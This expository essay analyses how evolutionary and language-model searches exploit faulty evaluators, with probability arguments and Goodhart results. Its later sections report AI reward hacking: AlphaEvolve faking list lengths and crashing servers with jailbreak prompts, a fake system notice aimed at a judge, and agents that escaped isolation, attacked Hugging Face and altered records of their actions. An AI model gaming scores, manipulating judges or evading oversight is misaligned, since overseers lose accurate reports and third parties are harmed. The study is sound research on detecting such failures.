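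The rules were short because the program that ran them evaluated them in a particular order. For example, a later rule doesn't need to exclude cases that an earlier rule has already handled. Hodjat's team could check the rules on every possible input because a multiplexer has a limited number of them. One with two address inputs and four data inputs has only 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A web server has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check GenProg's patches this way.

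Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could quickly find another way to walk if a leg was damaged. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

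Lehman and colleagues class this gait as a valid solution, and it fits the team's purpose, since a robot with badly damaged feet might need to walk that way. They don't say whether anyone tried it on the physical robot. If the real robot could not have walked that way, the gait would be another simulator exploit.

The purpose of an experiment with a robot arm is harder to pin down. The researchers had used a similar algorithm to find many ways of moving a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting the arm to push the box about clumsily. The algorithm evolved movements that forced the fingers open by striking the box against the gripper, which then held the box firmly. Lehman and colleagues list this among the exploits because it undermined an experiment meant to involve an arm that couldn't grasp, but the same movements would be an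 ingenious fix in a factory with a jammed gripper.

### Purpose, and performance outside the test

An evolutionary algorithm can't separate these cases, because selection uses only the score. Dharna and colleagues similarly attribute breakthroughs and exploits in AI more broadly to the same process of optimisation. A suspiciously good score doesn't settle the question either. Feldt was right to distrust his near-perfect aircraft brakes, but Hodjat's multiplexer was not an exploit.

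To tell an exploit from an invention, someone has to decide what the designer wanted and then check whether the evolved solution still provides it outside the test. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that were rewarded for following a trail of nutrients and penalized for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues count this as an elegant solution, although a counter with a fixed number of steps would fail on a trail of a different length. Ellefsen's networks, which alternated between eating and refusing, also relied on a regularity in the test, but they count as exploits because Ellefsen's team wanted to study learning, which alternation made unnecessary. The team that ran the trail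 experiment wanted to see how organisms would navigate a trail, and the step counter was a way of doing that.

The purpose also determines which conditions outside the test matter, namely those in which people intend to use the design. No design works everywhere, and even Hodjat's rules might fail in a program that evaluated them in a different order. Some evolved designs work better in their intended conditions than expected. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots that drove towards a light, often by spinning in loops instead of steering smoothly. The spinning robots looked inefficient, but they coped better than the textbook design with differences between individual robots, and kept working at speeds where that design failed. Peter Bentley evolved tables in a computer by rewarding features such as a flat top and stability under a load. Someone built one, and it was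 still in use nearly two decades later.

People can also change the purpose after they see the result. Layzell set out to evolve oscillators, and some of the failures became the subject of a paper about sensors. This is reasonable science, but it means almost any exploit can become an invention if somebody finds a use for it. Counting exploits therefore requires a fixed purpose. Qi and colleagues could count GenProg's exploits because each bug in the collection came with a corrected version of the program, which showed what a repair should achieve.

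## Why does blind selection find errors, and how much search does it need?

An evolutionary algorithm can reach an exploit through one lucky mutation or through a series of small gains. Luck is easier to calculate. If a fraction *p* of candidates trigger some error, and the program makes *N* candidates independently, the chance that at least one of them triggers it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Sims's longer runs tested about 24,000 different creatures. If one creature in 10,000 triggers an error, a run of that size has about a 91% chance of including such a creature. If only one in a million does, the chance is about 2.4%. When a fraction *p* of creatures trigger the error, a search needs about 0.7/*p* tries for an even chance of finding it and 3/*p* for a 95% chance. For the one-in-a-million error, an even chance takes about 700,000 creatures, or 29 runs.

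But an evaluator can have many errors. If it has a hundred, each triggered by one creature in a million, a single run will hit at least one about 91% of the time, even though a programmer looking at any one of them could reasonably conclude that it would never matter.

The fraction *p* is a fraction of the candidates the program actually makes, so it depends on the genotype and the mutation rule. For example, the overflow might have been too rare to find if Feldt's brake controllers had not been built from random arithmetic.

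### When half an exploit already pays

Suppose an exploit needs two mutations, each of which occurs in one offspring in 10,000. If neither has any effect alone, both must occur in the same offspring, which happens about once in 100 million offspring. A run of 24,000 creatures has about a 0.02% chance of producing the exploit.

If the first mutation raises the score by itself, selection keeps it. If each mutation gets half the run, or 12,000 tries, each search succeeds about 70% of the time, and both succeed about 49% of the time. Rewarding the first mutation makes the exploit about 2,000 times as likely.

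This calculation treats the tries as independent, although real offspring resemble their parents. It also assumes that the first mutation spreads through the population immediately and never gets lost. That is roughly right for a population like Sims's, where a fifth of the creatures survive each generation. A family whose members all survive grows about fivefold per generation, so it could take over the population in four generations. However, crossover might break up the combination, or another mutation might spoil it. The calculation also splits the run evenly between the two mutations, which underestimates the chance of finding both. If the search for the second starts as soon as the first turns up, that chance rises to about 69%.

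The advantage of cumulative selection grows quickly with the number of steps. Finding *k* such mutations all at once takes 1/*p*^*k* tries on average, while finding them one at a time takes *k*/*p*. For five mutations, each with a probability of one in 10,000, that is 10²⁰ tries compared with 50,000. Sims's twitching swimmers could evolve step by step because the energy added by the Euler method grew smoothly with the speed of the twitch. A slightly faster twitch scored slightly higher, so no single mutation had to produce the final creature.

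Some evidence from language models suggests that cumulative search goes further than a single large sample. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared ways of searching for loopholes in regulations, using the same number of attempts for each. Sampling all the attempts at once from a fixed model produced strategies close to what the model already wrote. Reinforcement learning, which updates the model during the search, kept reaching weaknesses that the other searches had not explored. This supports the idea that building on earlier gains helps, but it does not measure how much it helps evolution, because those updates use more information than blind mutation does.

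### The Price equation

Once an exploit exists, a short equation describes what selection does with it. George Price published it in the 1970s for use in biology, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for any population whose members leave different numbers of descendants. It has one term for selection and another for everything else that changes a trait between parent and offspring, such as mutation. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using this split to measure how much each part of an evolutionary algorithm contributes to its progress. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the second term is zero, which leaves

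change in mean *g* = Cov(*w*, *g*) / mean *w*

Here *g* is any measurable trait, and *w* is the number of copies each candidate leaves, which the algorithm sets from the candidate's measured fitness. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *g*), is positive if candidates with more copies tend to have more of the trait, and negative if they tend to have less.

Take four swimmers. Three are competent, with a true skill of 3, and the evaluator gives each of them a fitness of 1. The fourth has a true skill of only 1, but it triggers a bug and gets a fitness of 5. Let each swimmer leave as many copies as its fitness. Mean fitness is 2, mean skill is 2.5 and the covariance is −1.5, so mean skill changes by −1.5/2 = −0.75 and falls to 1.75. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, since three of the eight have a skill of 3 and the other five have a skill of 1. The trend continues if selection is repeated:

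| Generation | Mean measured fitness | Mean true skill |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 1.21 |

The equation contains only the trait and the numbers of copies, with no term for a goal, the experimenter's wishes or any knowledge the swimmers might have of the evaluator. The result would still be 1.75 if the fourth swimmer had understood the bug and triggered it on purpose. Frank makes a similar point about biology, where nature does not "know" the fitness of anything and populations accumulate information only because some members leave more descendants.

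Critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, object that the Price equation is a tautology, true whatever happens, and so explains nothing. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but argues that separating selection from everything else is useful. The objection does identify a limit for exploits, because the equation takes fitness values as given and so cannot predict whether a swimmer with a fitness of 5 will ever appear. But it does show that if one appears and its offspring inherit the trick, differences in the number of copies are enough to spread it.

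The equation also shows when errors in the evaluator reverse progress. Write each candidate's fitness as its true skill plus an error *e*. Then

Cov(*w*, *g*) = Var(*g*) + Cov(*e*, *g*)

where Var(*g*), the variance, measures how much skill differs across the population and is never negative. If the errors are unrelated to skill, the second term is zero and selection still raises mean skill. Skill falls only if the errors favour unskilled candidates strongly enough to outweigh the variance. In the example, the variance is 0.75 and the covariance between error and skill is −2.25.

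### Choosing the highest score

Even errors unrelated to skill make the winner look better than it is, because choosing the highest score tends to choose a large positive error too. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimated value should be expected to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are correct on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85.

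How fast this gets worse depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of *N* errors averages at most √(2 ln *N*), a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection. The bound is about 3.4 for 300 candidates and 4.5 for 24,000, so eighty times as much search raises it by only about a third. If extreme errors are more common, so that the chance of an error larger than *x* falls only as 1/*x*², the largest error grows roughly as the square root of *N*, and the same increase in search makes it about nine times as large. Feldt's overflow was more like this second kind of error than like ordinary measurement noise.

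The optimiser's curse is milder than exploitation, because an overrated winner may still be the best candidate available. It also includes overrating due to luck, which offspring do not inherit. A robot that scored well because it happened to start in a good position has no advantage when the program tests it again, whereas one that vibrates across the floor gets the same undeserved score in every test, and so do its descendants. Repeated testing therefore reduces errors due to luck but not those caused by a candidate's design, which cumulative selection can build on.

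### How further selection can do harm

Often an imperfect score is useful for a while and then becomes harmful. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A generator produces five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
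| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The scores are nearly right for the common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Now draw *n* outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Output e wins whenever it appears, so its chance of winning is 1 − 0.995^*n*, the same formula as for finding an exploit by luck. Wahi's values give these averages:

| Outputs drawn | Chance that e wins | Average measured score | Average true value |
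|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True value peaks at eight draws. At a hundred it is lower than with no selection, although the measured score is still rising. The procedure has no representation of which scores are faulty. Wahi also tries a second set of scores, in which the common output a has the largest error. Selection then lowers true value from the start. An error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

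This turning point can arrive very early or very late. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied the practice of generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. They suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selecting from a few answers helps and selecting from very many hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

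*n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the standard deviations differ by 1, the crossover comes at about 90 candidates for a gap of 3 between the means, about 3,000 for a gap of 4, and about 270,000 for a gap of 5. An evaluator with a gap of 4 could therefore work well on a few dozen trial designs and fail in a run of 24,000. The formula is a rough guide because it ignores the proportion of right answers, though that proportion matters less as *n* grows.

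Other results concern how the errors relate to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had linked the harm to long-tailed errors, but treated the errors as independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption in two cases. In one, the goal *G* and the error are both normally distributed around zero, and the goal varies more than the error. If we keep only candidates whose measured score *M* exceeds a high threshold *m*, the average goal among them is approximately

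*m* × Cov(*M*, *G*) / Var(*M*)

The covariance between score and goal appears here, as it does in the Price equation, and is always positive under these conditions. Harder selection therefore keeps improving the goal, even though the score becomes almost useless for ranking the remaining candidates.

In the other case, extreme errors are common and the largest ones tend to occur where the goal is lowest. The average goal then falls towards zero as the threshold rises. For one choice of error distribution, doubling the threshold divides the average goal by four. Surprisingly, the decline is faster when extreme errors are somewhat rarer, because of how the example ties errors to the goal. The length of the tail is therefore not enough on its own to predict the damage.

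In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. They represent each possible behaviour as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction through it. Optimisation moves the point in the direction of the measured reward until it reaches a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises that reward. Moving through the interior also improves the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, but moving along the face may not improve it.

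In a two-dimensional version, let *x* be the amount of real paddling a swimmer does and *y* the amount of twitching that exploits the simulator. Suppose the fitness function rewards *x* + *y*, the true value to the experimenter is 2*x* − *y*, and paddling cannot exceed 1. A swimmer that starts at zero and increases both equally reaches *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, where its fitness is 2 and its true value is 1. Paddling can't increase any further, but each additional unit of twitching still adds 1 to the fitness and subtracts 1 from the true value.

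Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens by generating many small artificial worlds, such as grids with rewards on certain squares. They made each imperfect reward by blending the true reward with a random one, then optimised it with increasing force. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real fitness functions fail.

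They also proved that someone who knows the largest possible angle between the measured and true rewards can choose a stopping point that guarantees no such fall. Stopping there prevented every fall in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. An experimenter who has just written a fitness function rarely knows that angle.

These optimisers had a complete description of each world and could calculate the best behaviour directly. The results therefore show what maximising a faulty reward does, but not whether a blind search would find the same behaviour. That difference matters even more in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed, imperfect objective will produce a catastrophe. In the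 same model, random behaviour is safe, and reaching the worst outcomes takes great competence.

### Which exploits a blind search finds

A blind search can find and keep an exploit only if the genotype can encode it, mutation can produce it, and it outscores its rivals once it appears. The exploit must also be common enough to turn up by chance, or be reachable through a series of steps that each raise fitness.

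Whether mutation can produce an exploit depends on what the candidates can affect. GenProg's candidates were programs running on a computer, so one of them could delete the files containing the correct answers. Sims's creatures could only apply forces to their own joints, so they could exploit the physics, but no mutation could give them access to the stored score.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, directly tested how much the other conditions matter, although with reinforcement learning rather than evolution. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes mark nonsense as correct, such as an answer that is just a single opening brace. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of nonsense and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the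 two rates to get the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step, which they called the exposure.

Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. In just six of the 12, that exploit was also the one the judge accepted most often. No exploit took hold in any of the 36 runs if its initial exposure was below about two undeserved rewards per 256-answer step.

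The researchers had to make the nonsense more common by adding examples of it to the model's earlier training. Without those examples, only 19 of 174,760 answers (about one in 9,000) contained any of the 14 kinds, and the control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps, although they were long enough for a few nonsense answers to appear. Lyu and colleagues' method changes the model only slightly for each rewarded answer, and the exploits that took hold were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they did. An evolutionary algorithm can copy a single successful candidate into the next generation, so it may need to find an exploit only once.

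The experiment also shows why an exploit has to outscore its rivals. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They never took hold on easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even at much higher exposure. The training method strengthens answers that score above their group's average, so an undeserved reward gives little advantage when most of the group has earned the same reward by solving the problem. Likewise, under the Price equation, a candidate's share of the population grows only if its fitness is above the mean.

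Blind search will usually miss an exploit that doesn't raise the score until it is complete. Suppose a simulator contains a leftover testing shortcut that gives the maximum score to any genotype containing a particular eight-letter password. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, so a run of 24,000 random tries would have about a one in nine million chance of success. A person who had read the code would need one try. But if the shortcut gave partial credit for each correct letter, a search that changed one letter at a time and kept every improvement would need fewer than 600 tries on average.

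Selection is also likely to miss exploits whose early steps lower the score. If only the top fifth of the population is kept, a creature with one of two required mutations will probably be removed before the second occurs. Both mutations would then have to occur together, as in the earlier calculation. An early success could also block a more elaborate exploit, much as Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers blocked continuous swimming.

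### Was Sims right to say "inevitably"?

Sims warned that creatures would "inevitably" exploit any energy leak. With unlimited search, this is true of any leak that can turn up by chance and gives higher fitness than its rivals. If each creature has probability *p* of finding the leak, the chance that at least one of *N* creatures finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. In a run of 24,000 creatures, whether any of them finds the leak depends on how large *p* is for that leak.

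The Euler leak met all the conditions, since every moving part used the faulty calculation and the gains were gradual.

Sims's warning also covered rounding errors, which are less promising. A number stored in the common 32-bit format is accurate to about one part in 17 million. Even if rounding raised a creature's energy by that amount at each of a thousand time steps, the total gain would be only about 0.006%. That could decide between two nearly tied creatures, but a slightly better paddle would help far more. A rounding error becomes useful only if a creature can amplify it, for example through a calculation that divides by a number close to zero.

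Lyu and colleagues' results also count against the word "any", since their judges accepted several kinds of nonsense that the model never learned to use. However, their longest runs were only 300 steps, and the model might have learned to use more of these with further training.

Sims's warning is more convincing as a claim about simulators with many flaws, because a hundred unlikely errors together can make some exploit very likely. Marklund and colleagues similarly observe that designers can rule out any single bad outcome once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Sims knew about the leaks his creatures had exploited but had no comparable record of the leaks they had missed.

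## What does knowledge of the evaluator add?

Someone who has read an evaluator's code can use a password hidden in it on the first try, while a blind search may need billions of tries. Many recent search programs fall between the two because they use a language model. The model has learned from human text how programs and tests usually work, and it may also have a description of the task, the scores of earlier attempts or even the scoring code.

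### A language model in place of random mutation

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps the selection step of artificial evolution but uses a language model to alter the programs. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a simple starting program, a description of the problem, and an evaluator that runs any program and returns a score. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs and asks the language model for altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the high scorers become parents in later cycles.

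The evolved program is usually a search algorithm. It gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and that object's score becomes the program's score. A single call to the language model can therefore produce a program that searches through millions of objects.

A language model can use information about what will score well, so its changes are not wholly blind. Sims's mutation rule would make the same changes with or without that information. One of the 67 problems asks for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a *q*-by-*q* grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that were smaller than the whole grid by an amount that grew like *q* log *q*. After the researchers told it that a saving of about *q*^1.5, which is much larger for big grids, was possible, it immediately found sets with savings of that order.

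### Exploits in language-model evolution

Georgiev and colleagues also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the evaluator. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a simple evaluator checks only a finite number of points. Suppose it checks 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Evaluators that consulted cheap, unreliable language models were another weak point.

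A blind search could also exploit the gaps between the points if its genotype encoded the frequency of a wave. Other exploits look much harder to reach blindly. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking (the usual term in machine learning for exploiting a score) as a frequent failure, but don't give a rate. According to one mathematician, AlphaEvolve created its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it.

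This trick works even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function. The programs are written in Python, where an object's length comes from the object's own code. Suppose an evaluator counts the points a program has found by taking the length of its list. The program can return a custom list whose code gives any number as its length. The evaluator then runs as written but gets a false count. The account is a single remark by a user, and it leaves open whether the language model's reasoning mentioned the evaluator.

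In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main run tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance. Some of the apparent progress was luck, because a probe's score depends partly on the random numbers it starts with. The researchers reduced this effect by training each design several times.

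The clearest exploit came from separate early runs, in which AlphaEvolve developed prompts to get past a model's safeguards. Some prompts became so long that they crashed the servers, and the metric counted a missing response as a success. GenProg's test software had a similar flaw, which caused it to treat a missing answer file as a perfect match. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure. They call this reward hacking "unintentional", and it could well have happened without any knowledge of the servers, since selection alone could have lengthened the prompts if longer ones caused more crashes.

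*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how far selection can spread an exploit. The researchers examined logs from 600 runs across five tasks and three evolutionary methods. In one task, programs had to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The best program scored about five times as high as programs the same model had written independently, but it scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. When the researchers credited only programs that scheduled every transaction, evolution's advantage fell to 2%.

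Another task was to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The simulator calculated the cost from connection data in the submitted plan, not from the original network, so a plan could deliver all the data at a calculated cost that was a fraction of the true one. Oved and colleagues ran the programs again and checked that all the data arrived, but this did not reveal the exploit. They found it only by comparing each plan's connections with the original network.

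### A critic before the run and a reviewer during it

AlphaEvolve runs can last days and use thousands of calls to a language model, so it helps to find faults in the evaluator before starting one. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a critique agent, a language model that scans the experiment for patterns that have led to exploits before. AlphaEvolve's developers wrote these patterns into the agent's instructions. Users can also run the evaluator on the starting program and inspect the result.

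The critique agent was good at spotting common problems, but new exploits still often appeared during runs. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians usually ran short experiments first and used the results to revise the evaluator before committing to a long run.

A reviewer can also check candidates as they appear. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which the language model works as an agent that can read files, run tests and fix its own errors. After a program gets its score, a separate agent inspects the code. If this agent judges the program an exploit, Vesper removes it from the pool of parents.

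They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. The score has a strict limit. If the radii are *r*₁ to *r*₂₆, the circles' total area, π(*r*₁² + … + *r*₂₆²), can't exceed 1. For a given total area, equal circles have the largest sum of radii, so

sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

The best human packing scores 2.634. Without the reviewer, runs with the stronger of two models reported scores above ten billion.

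The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs as exploits, or 16.6% when agents could also consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. At the 7.8% rate, the weaker model's roughly 376 programs would have included about 29 exploits. The reviewer used the weaker model too, so it might have missed some, but the weaker model's runs without a reviewer also produced no impossible scores. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, although they tested only one task, with two runs per condition.

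The reviewer's benefit is less clear. After the researchers discarded scores above 3, the best valid packing from the stronger model's runs without the database scored 2.63599 with or without a reviewer. For the weaker model, reviewing used up computing budget and the best score was slightly lower. The cutoff of 3 was enough to identify the absurd winners here, but it would not catch an exploit that scored 2.65.

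### Comparing ways to find loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* provides a more controlled comparison, using 72 simulated sets of rules. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations, such as airline ticket conditions, with the amendments that closed known loopholes removed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those same rules rewritten for invented worlds.

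A language model reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan. It doesn't see the simulator's list of possible actions or their consequences. A second language model translates the plan into actions and scores the outcome. After each round, the system writes a patch for every successful exploit, and later plans that violate a patch earn nothing.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compares four search methods, each given the same number of attempts. One-pass sampling makes all its attempts at once, without patches. Repeated prompting adds the patches to the prompt but leaves the model unchanged. The evolutionary search uses a language model to combine and mutate plans. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring plans more likely. The first three columns give the percentage of known loopholes each method found, and the last gives the percentage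 of its plans for real regulations that matched a known loophole.

| Search | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds | Matching plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 90.9 |
| Evolution | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 78.7 |
| One-pass sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 84.3 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 79.3 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, but evolution did about as well on planted loopholes and better in the invented worlds. The real loopholes had appeared in news reports and policy documents, so the model may have reproduced some from its training text.

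A language model wrote every plan, so none of these searches was blind. But the searches did not require an accurate model of the evaluator. In a separate test, the language model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher.

The researchers also asked the model directly to find loopholes. It often refused, but it almost never refused when asked to earn as many points as possible. They used the direct requests only to measure refusals, so we don't know how many of the loopholes the model could have listed without any search.

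Lyu's experiment with mathematics problems gave the model even less information about its evaluator. The model had picked up the planted nonsense answers in earlier training, including some that look like deliberate manipulation, such as a fake system notice ordering the judge to approve. So an answer that addresses the judge is weak evidence that the model represents the judge.

In the main runs, the planted nonsense made up about a quarter of the earlier training examples, which is far from natural. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with two kinds of nonsense, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one kind was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. Multiplying each kind's frequency by its acceptance rate correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether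 the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one.

### Agents that reasoned about their scorer

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

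Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. In their written reasoning, they discussed what the scorer might check and how to get around it. They had a model of the evaluator in the full sense, because they used their beliefs about the scoring to decide what to do.

An important part of that model was wrong. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and reject any obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented this check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed. A blind search would have submitted one of them and received the score. The agents instead spent much of their effort trying to defeat the supposed check.

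METR's evidence is unusually direct because it includes about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. The records were also missing some of the activity.

### When a learned exploit affects other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that exploiting tests can affect a language model's behaviour elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises and replicates the finding. Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The models that learned to exploit the tests also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training instructions described the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them, but the wider misconduct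 largely disappeared.

Jose and Stastny used a different model and 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The instructions included hints about how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how easily a model discovers exploits. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers also put the models in unrelated situations, including one in which a model could frame a colleague to gain influence. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

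In a repeat of the training, the instruction included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models trained this way also cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny report that another replication found no measurable benefit from this instruction on the models it tested.

They also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful for finding faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

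Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the model already associates reward hacking with misconduct, so training one strengthens the other. Nothing similar could happen to the wall-climbing robots in NERO, because their networks had no concept of cheating. It is also unlikely to happen in AlphaEvolve, because its loop changes the programs and not the language model that edits them.

### Five differences between blind and informed search

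Dharna and colleagues argue that large models can "supercharge" the failures seen in earlier AI systems. The evidence for this is stronger for some aspects of exploitation than for others.

Knowledge of the evaluator should reduce the number of tries a search needs, but none of these researchers ran random mutation and a language model on the same faulty evaluator and counted the tries before the first exploit. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from a language model, while an earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. Both systems use language models, though, so these figures don't compare a language model with random mutation. They also leave out the tests that each AlphaEvolve program runs itself, which may cover millions of objects. Blind search can also be quick when an exploit is close to the starting point, as it was in GenProg's short runs.

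Each informed try also uses more tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Oved and colleagues found that one new program from an evolutionary search took about six times as many tokens as one written independently. When they gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed the exploits, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

Knowledge should help most with exploits that need several steps and do not raise the score until all of them are in place. In the earlier two-step calculation, two independent one-in-10,000 mutations coincided in only one offspring in 100 million. A language model's changes are not independent in this way. Suppose it writes a custom list in one program in 10,000, and in a tenth of those it also changes how the list reports its length. The full trick then appears in one program in 100,000, a thousand times as often. These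 rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The advantage could also come from knowing Python well, without any knowledge of the particular evaluator.

METR describes another way to complete such exploits, in which some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Ordinary selection on individual scores would tend to remove a candidate that did this.

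The evidence of transfer to new tests is stronger for trained language models than for evolved candidates. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, a model trained only on real regulations found over 15 percentage points more loopholes in each of the other two sets than models trained on those sets directly. This suggests it had learned something general about finding loopholes. Experimenters have rarely tried evolved exploits on a second evaluator. The images that fooled AlexNet often fooled a similar network too, which shows that the two networks shared a weakness, but not that evolution would find the next weakness faster.

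Patches have mixed results against informed search. Kramár and colleagues dealt with the server crashes by changing one rule in their metric. Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by blocking one kind of nonsense answer. In two runs they blocked the answer that had won before, and a different exploit took hold with a delay of only 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other. The model already produced the replacement often enough to learn it without understanding the patch.

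The simulated regulations tested a longer series of patches. In five of these settings, scores peaked early in the 100 rounds, but reinforcement learning kept finding new loopholes. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, and later plans used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the patch. Access to the patches was not enough to give reinforcement learning its advantage, since repeated prompting also included them but found the fewest loopholes in the real regulations.

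Concealment differs most clearly in its timing, because selection can favour hiding from a check only if the check affects which candidates survive, whereas an agent that knows about evaluators can try to hide from a check it only expects. The Avida organisms that stalled on the test numbers spread because a real test was deleting their competitors. The agents METR studied looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions because they expected a check that apparently did not exist. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such alterations, all of them small.

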